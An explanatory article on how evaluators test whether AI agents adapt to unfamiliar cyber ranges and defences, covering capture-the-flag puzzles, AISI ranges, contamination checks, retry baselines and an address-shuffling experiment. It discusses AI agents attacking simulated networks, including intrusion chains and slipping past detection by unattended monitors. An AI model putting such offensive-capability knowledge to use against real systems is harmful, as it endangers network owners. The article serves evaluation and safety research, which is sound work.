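# Testing whether AI agents adapt to unfamiliar environments with varied defences

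## What these tests are and why evaluators run them

Adaptation tests place an AI agent in an environment it has not seen before, give it a goal, and record how far it gets by acting and observing the results. Adaptation here means improving through feedback from the environment, as opposed to relying on skills or answers the agent already had. The environment may be a simulated company network, a game without instructions, or ordinary software that was not modified for the test. Much of the recent work comes from cybersecurity, where evaluators also vary the defences, so a method that worked in one test may fail in the next. Governments, AI companies and their contractors use the results to judge what a new model could do for an attacker or a defender on unfamiliar systems.

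### The agent, its harness and its budget

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a terminal command. The software executes the action and adds the output to the text, which the model reads before writing its next action. The loop stops when the agent reaches the goal, gives up or runs out of budget. In their survey *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trace the change from model to agent to work since 2020, in which tool use and the retrieval of outside documents turned static models into systems that act over many steps. They also note that the model is the core of an agent but not all of it.

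The rest is the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. The same model may look better at learning with a harness that keeps notes from failed attempts than with one that discards them. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, a collection of security tests, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) set several pairings of model and harness against each other in twenty-minute matches. Their own pairing scored more than 2.6 times the points of the next best. That figure should be discounted because the team works at Alias Robotics, the company behind both the winning model and its harness, and because the comparison set the pairing's best results over four matches against rivals that had played one match each. By average share of the points, the pairing led by 69.6% to 42.6%. Every harness ran a different model, so the matches can't show how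 much of the lead came from the model and how much from the harness.

An agent's results also depend on its token budget, which caps how many tokens (words or fragments of words) it may read and write in one run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, allowed 2.5 million tokens per task in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. AISI estimated that with this budget Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of this kind that take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI chose a low cap to keep models comparable over the years, and says that the cap understates what they can do. On its larger simulated networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected that more would improve results further. A reported failure therefore applies to a model with a particular harness and token budget.

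### Puzzles and ranges

The oldest format in this field is the capture-the-flag puzzle, which AI evaluators borrowed from human hacking competitions. The agent connects to a server that has a security weakness and a secret string, called the flag, stored somewhere on it. The agent scores if it finds and submits the flag. A program can grade the attempt by comparing the submitted string with the flag.

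In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the institute came to change its methods, Ghanem (2025) explains why this suited AISI at first. Evaluators often have only a short time with an unreleased model, so they need results quickly. Public puzzles also let them compare the model with people, since hundreds of competitors have already tried the puzzles and the organisers know how long the first solution took. But competitors publish their solutions, so the answers are effectively online. A flag also shows only whether an agent succeeded, so AISI had to add checkpoints and review logs to see how far a failed agent had got.

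Ghanem also complains that the puzzles are unrealistic. Most run only on Linux servers and consist of a handful of containers, which are lightweight, isolated compartments for software. The containers can usually all reach each other, so a quick scan reveals the whole environment. The puzzles have few false leads and hardly ever include monitoring. Designers also leave out the tedious parts of a real intrusion because human players would not enjoy them, but Ghanem suspects those parts contain the interesting bottlenecks.

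A cyber range is a simulated computer network for attack and defence exercises. Ranges long predate AI agents and are still used mainly by people. Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026) describes a four-day exercise in which the Ohio National Guard, state agencies and private companies practised defending against simulated attacks. Ghanem looked at the existing ranges and found them a poor fit. Training ranges tend to steer the player towards one lesson, and others suited the reinforcement-learning systems of the early 2020s, which had different weaknesses from language models. AISI therefore built its own, running many virtual machines on large physical servers, which allowed separate network segments, several operating systems and real monitoring tools. AISI could also define success as an effect, such as getting data out of the network, instead of finding a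 string.

Ghanem prefers to design ranges by hand. Software can generate a network by picking weaknesses from a list and connecting them, but the result lacks a coherent story in which, say, a document on one machine describes how another part of the network works. An agent needs clues like this to learn from its surroundings. The two ranges in AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* require chains of 32 and 7 steps.

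A test can be called a "range" without having any of these features. CAIBench also has a cyber-range category, but its ten environments run in containers and come largely from public collections of practice machines. Most of them are closer to what Ghanem calls a puzzle than to what he calls a range.

Long chains of tasks reveal failures that single tasks do not. *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, is based on the observation that models often do well on separate tasks but fail to put them in order, follow a branch, or repair a problem they caused. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate operational risk. These failures seem to suggest the opposite, because a model that can do every task but cannot combine them is less dangerous than its single-task scores imply. Single-task scores are misleading in either case.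 Long chains also test whether a model can recover from its own errors, which is a large part of adaptation.

### Kinds of defence

Many tests have had little or no defence. AISI described its two ranges in May 2026 as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already had a foothold. Where defences exist, the most important factor for adaptation is whether they change while the agent works.

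A fixed defence does not change in response to the agent. Examples include patched software, separation between parts of a network, and endpoint protection (a program on each machine that blocks suspicious behaviour). Endpoint protection can stop one program after another, but it applies the same rules throughout, so the agent can rely on what it learns from a failed attempt. AISI's later range, Zero Energy, had this kind of defence. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it ran automated endpoint protection and had no security team, human or AI, to respond.

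In tests with detection but no response, sensors record what the agent does so that evaluators can measure it, but nobody acts on the alarms. Ghanem wanted monitoring tools in AISI's ranges to see whether an agent sets them off, and Booz Allen's *the offensive frontier ai as the attacker* scores models from network traffic, machine logs and intrusion alerts instead of from the models' own claims. To the agent, though, such a network behaves like an unwatched one, so a noisy agent and a stealthy one can both reach the goal. A score that counts only completion will rate them equally.

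A responding defender is a person or program that observes the agent and changes the environment during the test. A password that worked an hour ago may no longer work, and the agent has to notice the change. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, put defending agents built on language models into networks to play this role. CAIBench has a smaller version, in which each side patches its own services while attacking the other's. Its rules forbid defenders to change passwords or block all incoming connections, both of which a real security team might do within minutes, so an attacker's success there is weaker evidence that it could succeed against a real defence.

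### Kinds of unfamiliarity

"Unfamiliar" covers changes that make very different demands.

The mildest change is to give the same network new names and addresses. An agent that reproduces a memorised list of commands will fail, while one that looks up the new labels can carry on with the old plan. Honarvar and colleagues, whom Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite, do something similar with puzzles, rewriting a challenge into a family of variants that look different but behave identically.

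A new layout rearranges the same sorts of machines and weaknesses. The agent has to explore again and plan a new route, though it may already know how to do each step. A new defence blocks the usual method but leaves the goal, and perhaps the layout, unchanged. The agent must find out what is stopping it and look for another way.

New rules make an environment the most unfamiliar, because the agent can no longer assume that it knows what its actions do. Games without instructions are the purest example. Industrial robots are a partial one, since they use communication protocols that ordinary office networks lack. The company's own model, alias1, solved 6 of CAIBench's 27 robotics puzzles (22%), compared with 67% of the benchmark's basic set. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues attribute the drop to training data with little robotics in it. They may well be right, but the robotics puzzles are also harder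 on the benchmark's own difficulty scale, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop comes from unfamiliarity.

Separating the two requires an experiment that changes one thing at a time. The US Department of Energy offers a tool called Stormbreaker for this. In one mode, the user varies a component, such as the prompt, tools or environment, and measures the effect. In the other, the scenario gets harder until the model fails.

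### What happens in a run

Suppose an agent starts on one machine in a simulated network, and its goal is on another. It lists what it can reach and tries the obvious approach. The attempt fails with an error message.

The message could mean that the credentials are wrong, that the target does not accept connections from this part of the network, or that a protective program blocked the attempt. An agent that adapts tries a small action whose result depends on which explanation is true. After ruling one out, it tries a different route and gets into a machine where a detail it noted earlier but could not use becomes relevant. Then it meets the next block. Ghanem describes ranges as requiring this sort of backtracking, with the agent carrying a discovery from one part of the network to another. Help Net Security quotes AISI's report as saying that the models in the Zero Energy runs "formed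 hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools.

An agent that does not adapt may keep sending small variations of a refused request until it runs out of tokens. It may also break something it needs later and never connect the resulting failure with what it did. If the budget is short, an agent that adapts and one that does not can both score zero, which is one reason evaluators keep the full log.

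### Why fixed puzzle sets stopped being enough

A test saturates when the best systems solve nearly all of it, so their scores no longer distinguish them. As an example, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite CAIBench for a rise in solve rates on capture-the-flag puzzles from 6% to over 75% within twenty months. However, the CAIBench paper reports one round of tests from 2025 and no trend. Its best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 75% of a basic set of 23 puzzles, which matches the upper end of the claim, but the paper's results include neither the 6% nor the twenty-month period. On Cybench, a harder and widely used set of competition puzzles, the same model solved only 46%. It is better not to cite the claimed rise until someone shows where it comes from.

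Other results also point to saturation. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93% of Cybench with one attempt per puzzle. The gap between 46% and 93% doesn't measure progress between the models, because different testers produced the scores with different harnesses, but a score of 93% leaves little room for improvement. AISI's evidence is stronger because AISI doesn't sell models. Its suite of self-contained tasks includes six that it estimates would take an expert more than eight hours. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the low token cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time under the cap, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted it. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate its measure.

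Public puzzles also had the problem Ghanem mentioned, that their solutions were online. A high score on an old puzzle may reflect skill or a published answer in the training data, and evaluators can't tell which from the score alone.

Evaluators have responded in several ways. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues list tests that run inside live competitions, where no solution exists yet, and tests that move real software flaws into programs where the model has not seen them. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, includes a suite that uses current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaw. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the suite's easy tasks, compared with 14% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it has built progressively harder tests since 2023. But a harder test is not necessarily an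 unfamiliar one, because an agent could solve a longer puzzle of a known type by using more of the same skill, without learning anything on the way.

Evaluators also run these tests to inform decisions about release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a top tier named "critical". According to SecurityWeek, a model reaches that tier if it can, without human help, develop attacks on previously unknown flaws in hardened, real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a whole attack alone from a high-level goal. A score on old puzzles cannot show whether a model meets either condition, since a real target has its own layout and defences, and no designer has made sure that a way in exists. In May 2026, AISI acknowledged that its own results did not show how the models' abilities would translate to defended, real-world systems, and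 said it was building new ranges and adding active defences. By December it had results from Zero Energy, which, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), has stronger security controls than its predecessor and no deliberately planted route to the goal.

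## How adaptation differs from prior exposure

An agent that reaches the goal in a network it has never seen may have learned how as it went, known enough beforehand, or made enough attempts to succeed by luck. The score is the same in each case, but the grounds for expecting the agent to succeed on the next network differ.

### Four routes to success

An agent might get into a protected service on a new network by recalling the solution. If its training data included a walkthrough of this network, or of a close variant, the agent can reproduce the steps with almost no information from the environment.

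An agent can also succeed without adapting, by transferring a general skill. It has never seen this network, but it knows this type of service and the mistakes that administrators make with it, so its first sensible attempt works without it having learned anything from the network.

The agent may also retry until something works. If each attempt has a modest chance of success, the agent will usually succeed after enough attempts, even if it forgets each failure immediately.

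An agent adapts, in the strict sense, only when it learns from feedback, so that what one attempt reveals improves its chances on the next.

Most real runs succeed through a mix of recall, retrying, learning from earlier attempts and general skill, so it helps to remove one at a time and see whether the agent still succeeds. Evaluators can prevent recall by changing the environment so that the published steps no longer work, and prevent retrying by allowing only one attempt. Wiping the agent's memory between attempts removes what it learned from earlier ones and leaves the rest in place. Evaluators can't remove general skill in a comparable way, so they mostly infer transfer from the success that the other routes don't explain.

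### Chollet's definition

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence that rests on a similar distinction. For Chollet, skill is what a system can already do, and intelligence is the efficiency with which it acquires new skill. He stated the definition in terms of algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a thing by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Leaving aside the averaging over tasks and over possible courses of training, each task contributes roughly

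skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the part of the solution the system has before it starts. Experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution the system could not have got just by solving the training examples. Priors and experience are both in the denominator, so a system that starts with nearly the whole answer gets little credit for a perfect score. Developers can raise skill by adding knowledge or training data, but the definition discounts these additions.

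Nobody can compute this quantity for a language model, because no general procedure finds the shortest program and nobody can list everything that the training data contributed to a particular solution. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks work around this by limiting the prior knowledge a task requires. The games in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) rely on notions such as objects, simple geometry and intuitive physics, and contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes these notions as knowledge that children typically acquire before the age of four. Cyber evaluators can't do the same, because a network that required no knowledge of products or protocols would not resemble a real one.

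*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in dialogue form, questions this definition. It grants that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. This doubt has little effect on adaptation tests, which need to measure learning but don't need a theory of intelligence. The paper's question about what "efficiency" means matters more for them. *ARC-AGI-3* counts only actions that change the game, not reasoning or internal tool calls, so an agent that reasons at great length before each move can still rate as efficient. An evaluator who counted tokens might rank the same agents differently.

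*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also objects that this approach may define general intelligence so narrowly around one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark measures aptitude for those puzzles. The objection seems right about the benchmarks but less so about the definition, which leaves the range of tasks open.

A deeper disagreement is over whether a single scale of intelligence makes sense. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against linear models of intelligence and expect AI to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. If so, an agent might work out the rules of a network faster than any person and still be very bad at an unfamiliar game, and averaging the two results would misrepresent both abilities. A claim about adaptation should therefore name the kind of environment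 the evidence comes from.

### Hard cases

A network that nobody has seen before may still consist of well-known commercial products. Its layout is new, but manuals and public lists of weaknesses for every product are in the agent's training data. An agent that scans the network, recognises a product and exploits a known weakness is transferring a skill. It reads the environment's output, but a fixed rule (identify, look up, exploit) would have produced the same actions. Adaptation starts when the rule fails, for example because the administrator has patched the weakness, and the agent uses that failure to find something else that works.

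Many cases fall between these. For example, an agent may find a password on one machine and use it on another an hour later. The password is specific to this network, so the agent must have learned it there, and it would finish a second attempt faster if it kept its memory. This fits the definition of adaptation, though looking for passwords and trying them elsewhere is a standard technique. The term "adaptation" covers both learning where things are and learning that the environment works differently than expected, although the first is easier.

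An agent trained on thousands of simulated networks may not need to adapt to a new one, even though its training data contains no solution to that network. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this can happen. A developer has a model generate more tasks of the same type, solve them and check the solutions, then trains on the successful reasoning and repeats the cycle, possibly for millions of tasks. The training then covers the space of possible tasks so densely that any new task is close to a familiar one. Chollet and colleagues call this knowledge-dependent overfitting and regard it as a new form of contamination.

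Practice on many simulated networks exposes an agent to their variations, but it could also teach the agent how to explore. The agent would be adapting whenever it used that skill to discover something new. Evaluators can test for this by changing something the simulator never varied, such as the type of defence. An agent that learned only the simulator's variations should do much worse, while one that learned to explore should recover at least some of the lost performance. An agent that never adapts could still be dangerous, because it could break into real company networks if they resemble the simulated ones closely enough.

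People can also do the learning and pass it to the agent through the harness. The foundation had researchers build harnesses around three of its public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of them. In another game, it scored 0% either way. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as clear evidence that gains on seen games do not carry over to unseen ones. But neither game was among the three the researchers started from, so the example shows only that a harness can contain a strategy that suits some games and not others, and that a high score may reflect what the harness's builders worked out. This is why Chollet's framework also considers whether a task is new to a system's developers, as well as to the system itself.

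### The generalisation gap and the adaptation gain

The generalisation gap, which is the score on familiar environments minus the score on unfamiliar ones, helps separate adaptation from prior exposure. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measures such a drop after reassigning the addresses in a simulated network. If the unfamiliar environments are no harder, a large gap suggests that the agent relied on something specific to the familiar ones. A small gap means that the agent coped with the unfamiliar environments, but it doesn't show how.

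The adaptation gain is an agent's score in an unfamiliar environment when it keeps its memory of earlier attempts, minus its score in the same environment when that memory is wiped. Evaluators must allow the same number of attempts in both conditions and reset the environment after each attempt. Without the reset, an open connection or a leftover file could help the agent on its next attempt even if it remembered nothing.

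In an invented example, two agents each get many series of five attempts in an unfamiliar network. An agent's score is the share of series in which it reaches the goal at least once. On a familiar network, both agents score 80%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar network | 80% | 80% |
| Unfamiliar network, memory kept | 60% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar network, memory wiped | 25% | 56% |
| Generalisation gap | 20 points | 20 points |
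| Adaptation gain | 35 points | 4 points |

Most of A's success depends on what it learned in earlier attempts, and almost none of B's does. An ordinary report would miss this difference because it would give only the first two rows, where the agents look equally good. B may have strong general skills or may have seen this network in training, and the table doesn't show which. B may still be the more worrying attacker, since it has the better chance against a target that allows only a few attempts.

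The gain can misstate how well an agent adapts. An agent that already scores 97% with its memory wiped can improve by at most three percentage points, however well it learns. Prior exposure usually reduces the gain because it raises the memory-wiped score. But it could inflate the gain if feedback from the first attempt helps the agent work out which remembered solution applies.

Keeping the memory does not guarantee that the agent learns from it. *From Player to Master* (2026) compares memory conditions for language-model agents that play repeated games against an opponent. On its poker measure, the agent scored −1.36 without memory, −0.23 with structured notes on earlier games, and 2.03 after reinforcement learning trained the system to write better notes. On StreamBench, a benchmark that gives an agent feedback on each task in a sequence, supplying the full history of earlier tasks gave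 only marginal gains over no memory. A low adaptation gain may therefore reflect poor note-keeping in the harness, even if the model could have learned more with better notes.

In the poker experiment, the agent scored only −0.48 when it was told the opponent's true strategy, compared with 2.03 when it had the trained notes. The notes must therefore have contained more than a description of the opponent. Some of the rest may be general poker advice that the note-writer learned in training and would have written for any opponent. To test for this, a third condition would give the agent notes from playing a different opponent or, in a cyber test, from working on a different network. Any improvement from those notes would not be due to feedback in the environment under test.

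### The retry baseline

An agent that learns nothing can still look persistent and successful. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent with no memory that has a p = 0.1 chance of solving a task on each attempt has about an 88% chance of solving it at least once in k = 20 attempts. Evaluators who report only that an agent solved a task within 20 attempts have therefore shown very little about learning. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) covers an evaluation that repeated one scenario 100 times per agent and found that agents' success rates ranged from 25% to 85%. Even at 25%, an agent with no memory would succeed at least once in five attempts about 76% of the time.

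Designers can reduce the problem by making blind success rare. The foundation required that random play solve a level of its games no more than once in 10,000 tries. At that rate, 20 random attempts succeed about 0.2% of the time, but 1,000 attempts succeed nearly 10% of the time. A language model's guesses are much better than random, so it could still succeed through retrying in a game that passes this check. The relevant p is the agent's own success rate with its memory wiped.

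To separate retrying from learning, evaluators can measure the chance of success on each attempt, counting only the series that have not yet succeeded. This chance stays flat if the agent merely retries and rises if it learns. The overall success rate can hide this difference. An agent with a 2% chance on each of the first ten attempts and a 17% chance on each of the next ten would finish at about 87%, nearly the same as an agent with a steady 10% chance on all twenty.

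This works for a single task. Across a mixture of tasks, the curve falls even if the agent neither learns nor forgets, because the easy tasks drop out first. If half the tasks have a 50% chance of being solved per attempt and the other half 2%, the average is 26% on the first attempt and 18% on the second, counting only the tasks still unsolved. An agent that learns could therefore show a flat curve on such a set. The formula can also mislead when p is an average across tasks. If an agent always solves 10% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average p is 0.1, and the formula predicts that it will have solved 88% of them after 20 attempts, when it will still have solved only 10%. It is safer to compare the curves with memory kept and memory wiped on the same tasks.

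Even a rising curve may show only the most basic kind of learning. Suppose that one of 20 equally plausible settings works, and the agent tries one setting per attempt. If its memory is wiped after each attempt, it has about a 64% chance of finding the right setting within 20 attempts. If it keeps its memory, it rules out the settings that failed and is certain to find the right one. Keeping a list of failures therefore produces an adaptation gain of 36 points, slightly more than agent A's. This counts as adaptation because the agent used feedback from the environment, but it gives no reason to expect that the agent could work out why the other 19 settings failed.

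### Learning within one long run

Many cyber tests give an agent one long run instead of a series of separate attempts. Evaluators then have no clear point at which to wipe the agent's memory. They also don't know k, the number of attempts, because the agent may have retried hundreds of times. Its later attempts start from different positions than its earlier ones, so if it succeeds more often towards the end, it may have learned something, or it may have reached a part of the network with weaker protection.

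One option is to withhold lessons from the agent during a run. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) tests a harness that extracts lessons after each step and gives them to the agent. On WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on websites, one model succeeded 57.8% of the time with the full system. Success fell to 51.2% when the harness still extracted lessons but withheld them during the run, and to 49.8% when it extracted them only after the run ended. These drops of 6.6 and 8.0 points are perhaps the closest measure of how much an agent gains by adapting within a single run. On ALFWorld, where agents do household tasks in a text-based simulation, the corresponding drops ranged from 0.9 to 2.4 points across two models, small enough that chance could explain them.

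The comparison measures only how much the lessons recorded by the harness contributed. An agent can also learn from raw output still in its context, which would remain even if the notes were withheld. A more direct experiment would save the state of the network and the agent partway through a run, then restart from that point many times, with and without one key observation. If the agent gets past the next obstacle only when it has seen the observation, the observation caused the success. If evaluators have only one run and no saved copies of its state, they have to rely on the run record.

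### Checking for prior exposure

Wiping an agent's memory between attempts doesn't remove what it learned in training, so evaluators need other checks to tell whether agent B's 56% came from skill or prior exposure. Each of these checks can miss something.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a thorough example of prior exposure. The benchmark consists of 500 software problems from public code projects, with hidden tests for the fixes. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, over up to 15 turns, about what they remembered. GPT-5 had access to the real fixes, so when a model appeared to have had strong exposure, a separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, reproduced original fixes or specific wording from some of the problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash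 did so when given only the task's identification number.

Exposure also seems to have affected the results. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter name that the task description never mentioned and that coding skill alone could not have supplied. The model's reasoning referred to the parameter and to the software version that introduced it. The audit does not estimate how many points exposure added, so it can't be used to correct old scores.

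OpenAI's advice includes password protection and canary strings, which are unique strings that designers put in test files so that developers can filter those files out of their training data. A model that can reproduce the string has probably been trained on the files, but one that can't may still have been trained on the answers, because people who discuss or copy a solution seldom copy the string too. Canary strings would not have protected SWE-bench Verified, because its fixes were in public code projects before the benchmark existed.

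Private environments give better protection, as long as they stay private. The foundation keeps two private sets of 55 games each. It uses one to test commercial models through their makers' servers, accepting a small risk that the games will leak. Far fewer people have access to the other. But keeping tasks secret does not make them unfamiliar if they resemble the public ones. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark, the model's reasoning matched numbers to colours as the benchmark does, although the prompt included neither the mapping nor the benchmark's name. *ARC-AGI-3* treats this as a sign that ARC-AGI data is well represented in the model. This is good evidence that the model had seen the public material, but much weaker evidence for the foundation's further belief that frontier models have in effect trained on a dense sample of similar tasks. It doesn't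 suggest that private answers leaked.

The foundation responded by making its private games unlike the public ones. It also checks whether two games are too similar. They probably share too much if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. Cyber evaluators could adapt this check to test whether two networks require different solutions.

Another check is to test agents in environments created after developers collected the training data, which the model cannot have memorised. *CTFusion* (2026) does this by entering agents in live capture-the-flag competitions. According to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026), agents solved 14.4% of an older public set and 6.3% of the live challenges. Exposure may not explain the whole 8.1-point gap, because the live challenges may have been harder, and agents with internet access can look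 up solutions to old puzzles during the run. A new challenge can also reuse an old trick that appeared in the training data, and the protection against memorisation ends once competitors publish their solutions.

Altered copies can hold the underlying problem fixed. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites a faithful re-creation of a well-known mathematics test on which accuracy fell by up to 8%. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar and Coppock (2026) tried 13 combinations of model and settings on rewritten versions of known cybersecurity puzzles. Renaming things and inserting extra code had little effect on scores, but combined changes and heavier disguises lowered them.

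Neither result shows whether the agent had seen the puzzles before. An agent that remembers the trick behind a puzzle can still apply it after the names have changed, so robustness to renaming rules out only the shallowest memorisation. A drop in scores under heavy disguise doesn't prove memorisation either, because such changes also demand more sophisticated use of tools, as Honarvar and Coppock found. A control group of new puzzles, disguised in the same way, would help. If scores fall equally on old and new puzzles, the disguise made them harder, whereas a larger fall on the old ones would make exposure the likelier explanation.

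Evaluators can also test a model's memory directly. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes hiding one of the options in a multiple-choice question and asking the model to restore it. Leading commercial models did so far more often than chance would predict on a widely used knowledge test. But a model that fails to restore the text may still have seen it in training. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), further training on fresh data diluted the effect of exposure, and fine-tuning could overwrite memorised problems. Those experiments used models of at most 344 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the effects may differ in size for larger models. Memory tests also suit fixed texts better than environments, because the solution to a network is a procedure, which a model might carry out correctly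 without being able to recite any of the original walkthrough.

A test can pass every check for exposure and still be flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its probes had found fewer and milder traces of exposure there, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

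## Experiments that change the network or the defence but keep the goal

Comparisons between old and new puzzles mix unfamiliarity with difficulty. A controlled experiment avoids some of this problem by keeping the goal and changing one feature of the environment. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Lukáš and colleagues changed only the network addresses of the computers in a simulated company, which is about the smallest change possible.

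### One network with six sets of addresses

Their simulator, NetSecGame, contains 11 computers and four networks. Two of the networks are internal, one for staff and one for servers, with five computers each. An agent starts on a random staff computer. To win, it must find the server that holds certain data, take control of it and send the data to a machine on the internet, all within 100 steps. It can take five types of action, such as scanning a network or searching a computer for data, but only on addresses it has already discovered. A firewall lets staff computers reach three of the servers and blocks all other traffic between the two internal networks. The firewall rules are the same in all six layouts.

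The researchers trained the agents on five layouts and tested them on the sixth. Most of the agents are small programs, rather than language models, that learn by reinforcement (trial and error with rewards). DQN and DDQN estimate how much reward each action will bring. The conceptual agent does the same but works with descriptions of computers instead of addresses. MAML and Reptile can keep learning in the new layout. ReAct prompts a language model to reason and then choose an action, while LLM-BERT uses the same model to reason but uses smaller models to choose the action.

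| Agent | What it starts with | Updates itself on the new layout | Win rate, familiar layouts | Win rate, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | No | n/a | 6% |
| DQN (two versions) | Hand-made features | No | 25% and 35% | 2–3% |
| DDQN | Pretrained text encoder | No | 100% or 0% (the paper gives both) | 0% |
| Conceptual | Hand-written rules | No | 95% in four of five training runs | 66% |
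| Reptile | Hand-made features | Yes | Unstable | 3% |
| MAML | Hand-made features | Yes | 35–42% | 40% |
| LLM-BERT | Pretrained language models | No | 52% | 52% |
| ReAct | Pretrained language model | No | Never trained | 95% |

### Why new addresses break a learned policy

DDQN is the clearest example of how memorising addresses can make an agent fail. Its input is a text listing everything it has discovered so far, including addresses. An encoder turns this text into a long list of numbers, from which DDQN learns to estimate the reward for each action. When the researchers encoded states of the same network under four address ranges, the encodings formed four separate clusters. DDQN therefore treated a familiar situation with new addresses as one it had never encountered, and its reward estimates there were useless. It spent nearly the whole run on early exploration and never won.

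How much it lost is unclear. The paper's results section reports a perfect record for it on the training layouts, but the analysis of its behaviour reports a win rate of zero on a familiar layout.

The same explanation doesn't fit DQN, because none of its 12 inputs is an address. They are things like the number of services on a computer or whether the firewall blocks a connection, so renaming should hardly change them. The 25% and 35% in the table also come from separate agents that trained and played on a single layout, so they don't measure how well the five-layout agents did on the layouts they trained on.

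Part of DQN's collapse may have come from the researchers switching off random moves for the test. During training, the agents mixed random moves into their play, and the five-layout versions won 35% to 37% of the time. On a single unchanged layout, switching off the random moves coincided with a fall of 16 to 22 points. A policy without random moves can repeat a useless action forever, which would also explain how DQN did worse than the random agent. Testing the frozen five-layout agents on their own training layouts would separate this effect from the effect of new addresses.

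### Abstraction and meta-learning

The conceptual agent avoids the problem by never learning about addresses. Hand-written rules replace each address with a description, such as a computer under the agent's control that offers a certain service. The agent chooses an action using these descriptions, and the rules translate the chosen description back into a real address. If several computers fit, the rules typically pick one at random.

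This agent won 66% of its games on the new layout, the best result of any agent without a language model. Its win rate was still about 30 points lower than in training, which is odd for an agent that never sees an address. The random choice between matching computers can't explain the drop, because it also applied on the familiar layouts. The descriptions include running numbers (host 0, host 1). If the numbering depended on the addresses, the new layout could have scrambled it, but this is a guess. The agent also had advantages apart from abstraction. Its rules removed repeated and impossible actions from its options, and it trained for 331,000 games, compared with DQN's 5,000.

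Meta-learning takes the opposite approach and lets the agent change after it arrives. Ordinary training looks for one set of parameters θ that does well on average across the training layouts. MAML looks for a θ that is a good place to start learning from. On each training layout i, it plays some games and takes a small step that reduces its loss Lᵢ there:

θᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here α is the step size. The agent then plays more games with the updated parameters θᵢ, and MAML adjusts the original θ to reduce the sum of the losses Lᵢ(θᵢ). This optimises the starting point for how well the agent plays after learning, rather than before it. Reptile, a related method that takes less computation, simply moves θ towards each θᵢ.

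In the test, MAML played 150 practice games on the new layout, updated itself three times, and then won 40% of 350 further games. This is the experiment's most direct attempt at adaptation in the strict sense, but the adaptation gain can't be calculated because the paper does not report how MAML would have scored without the three updates. DQN had the same inputs and made no updates, but the gap between its score and MAML's can't substitute for that gain because MAML trained for 20 times as many games. Reptile scored only 3% with the same inputs, network and update procedure as MAML, which shows that being allowed to update is not enough. A real company would also be unlikely to overlook the failed intrusions from 150 practice games of up to 100 steps each.

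### What the language model's 95% shows

ReAct, running OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, won 250 of 263 games on the new layout and averaged 28 steps per win. Lukáš and colleagues conclude that pretrained language models were the most robust to new addresses. The result is clear enough, but it doesn't show that the language model adapted better than the other agents.

ReAct began with far more knowledge than the reinforcement learners. Its training text very likely included many accounts of intrusions, and its prompt explained the simulator's rules and gave examples of valid actions. The reinforcement learners had to learn from rewards alone that scanning comes before taking over a server. ReAct also used much more computing power, since it called a large model at every step. The researchers acknowledge these differences in a table of each agent's privileges, and they present the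 study as a comparison of complete designs, whose results can't be attributed to any single component.

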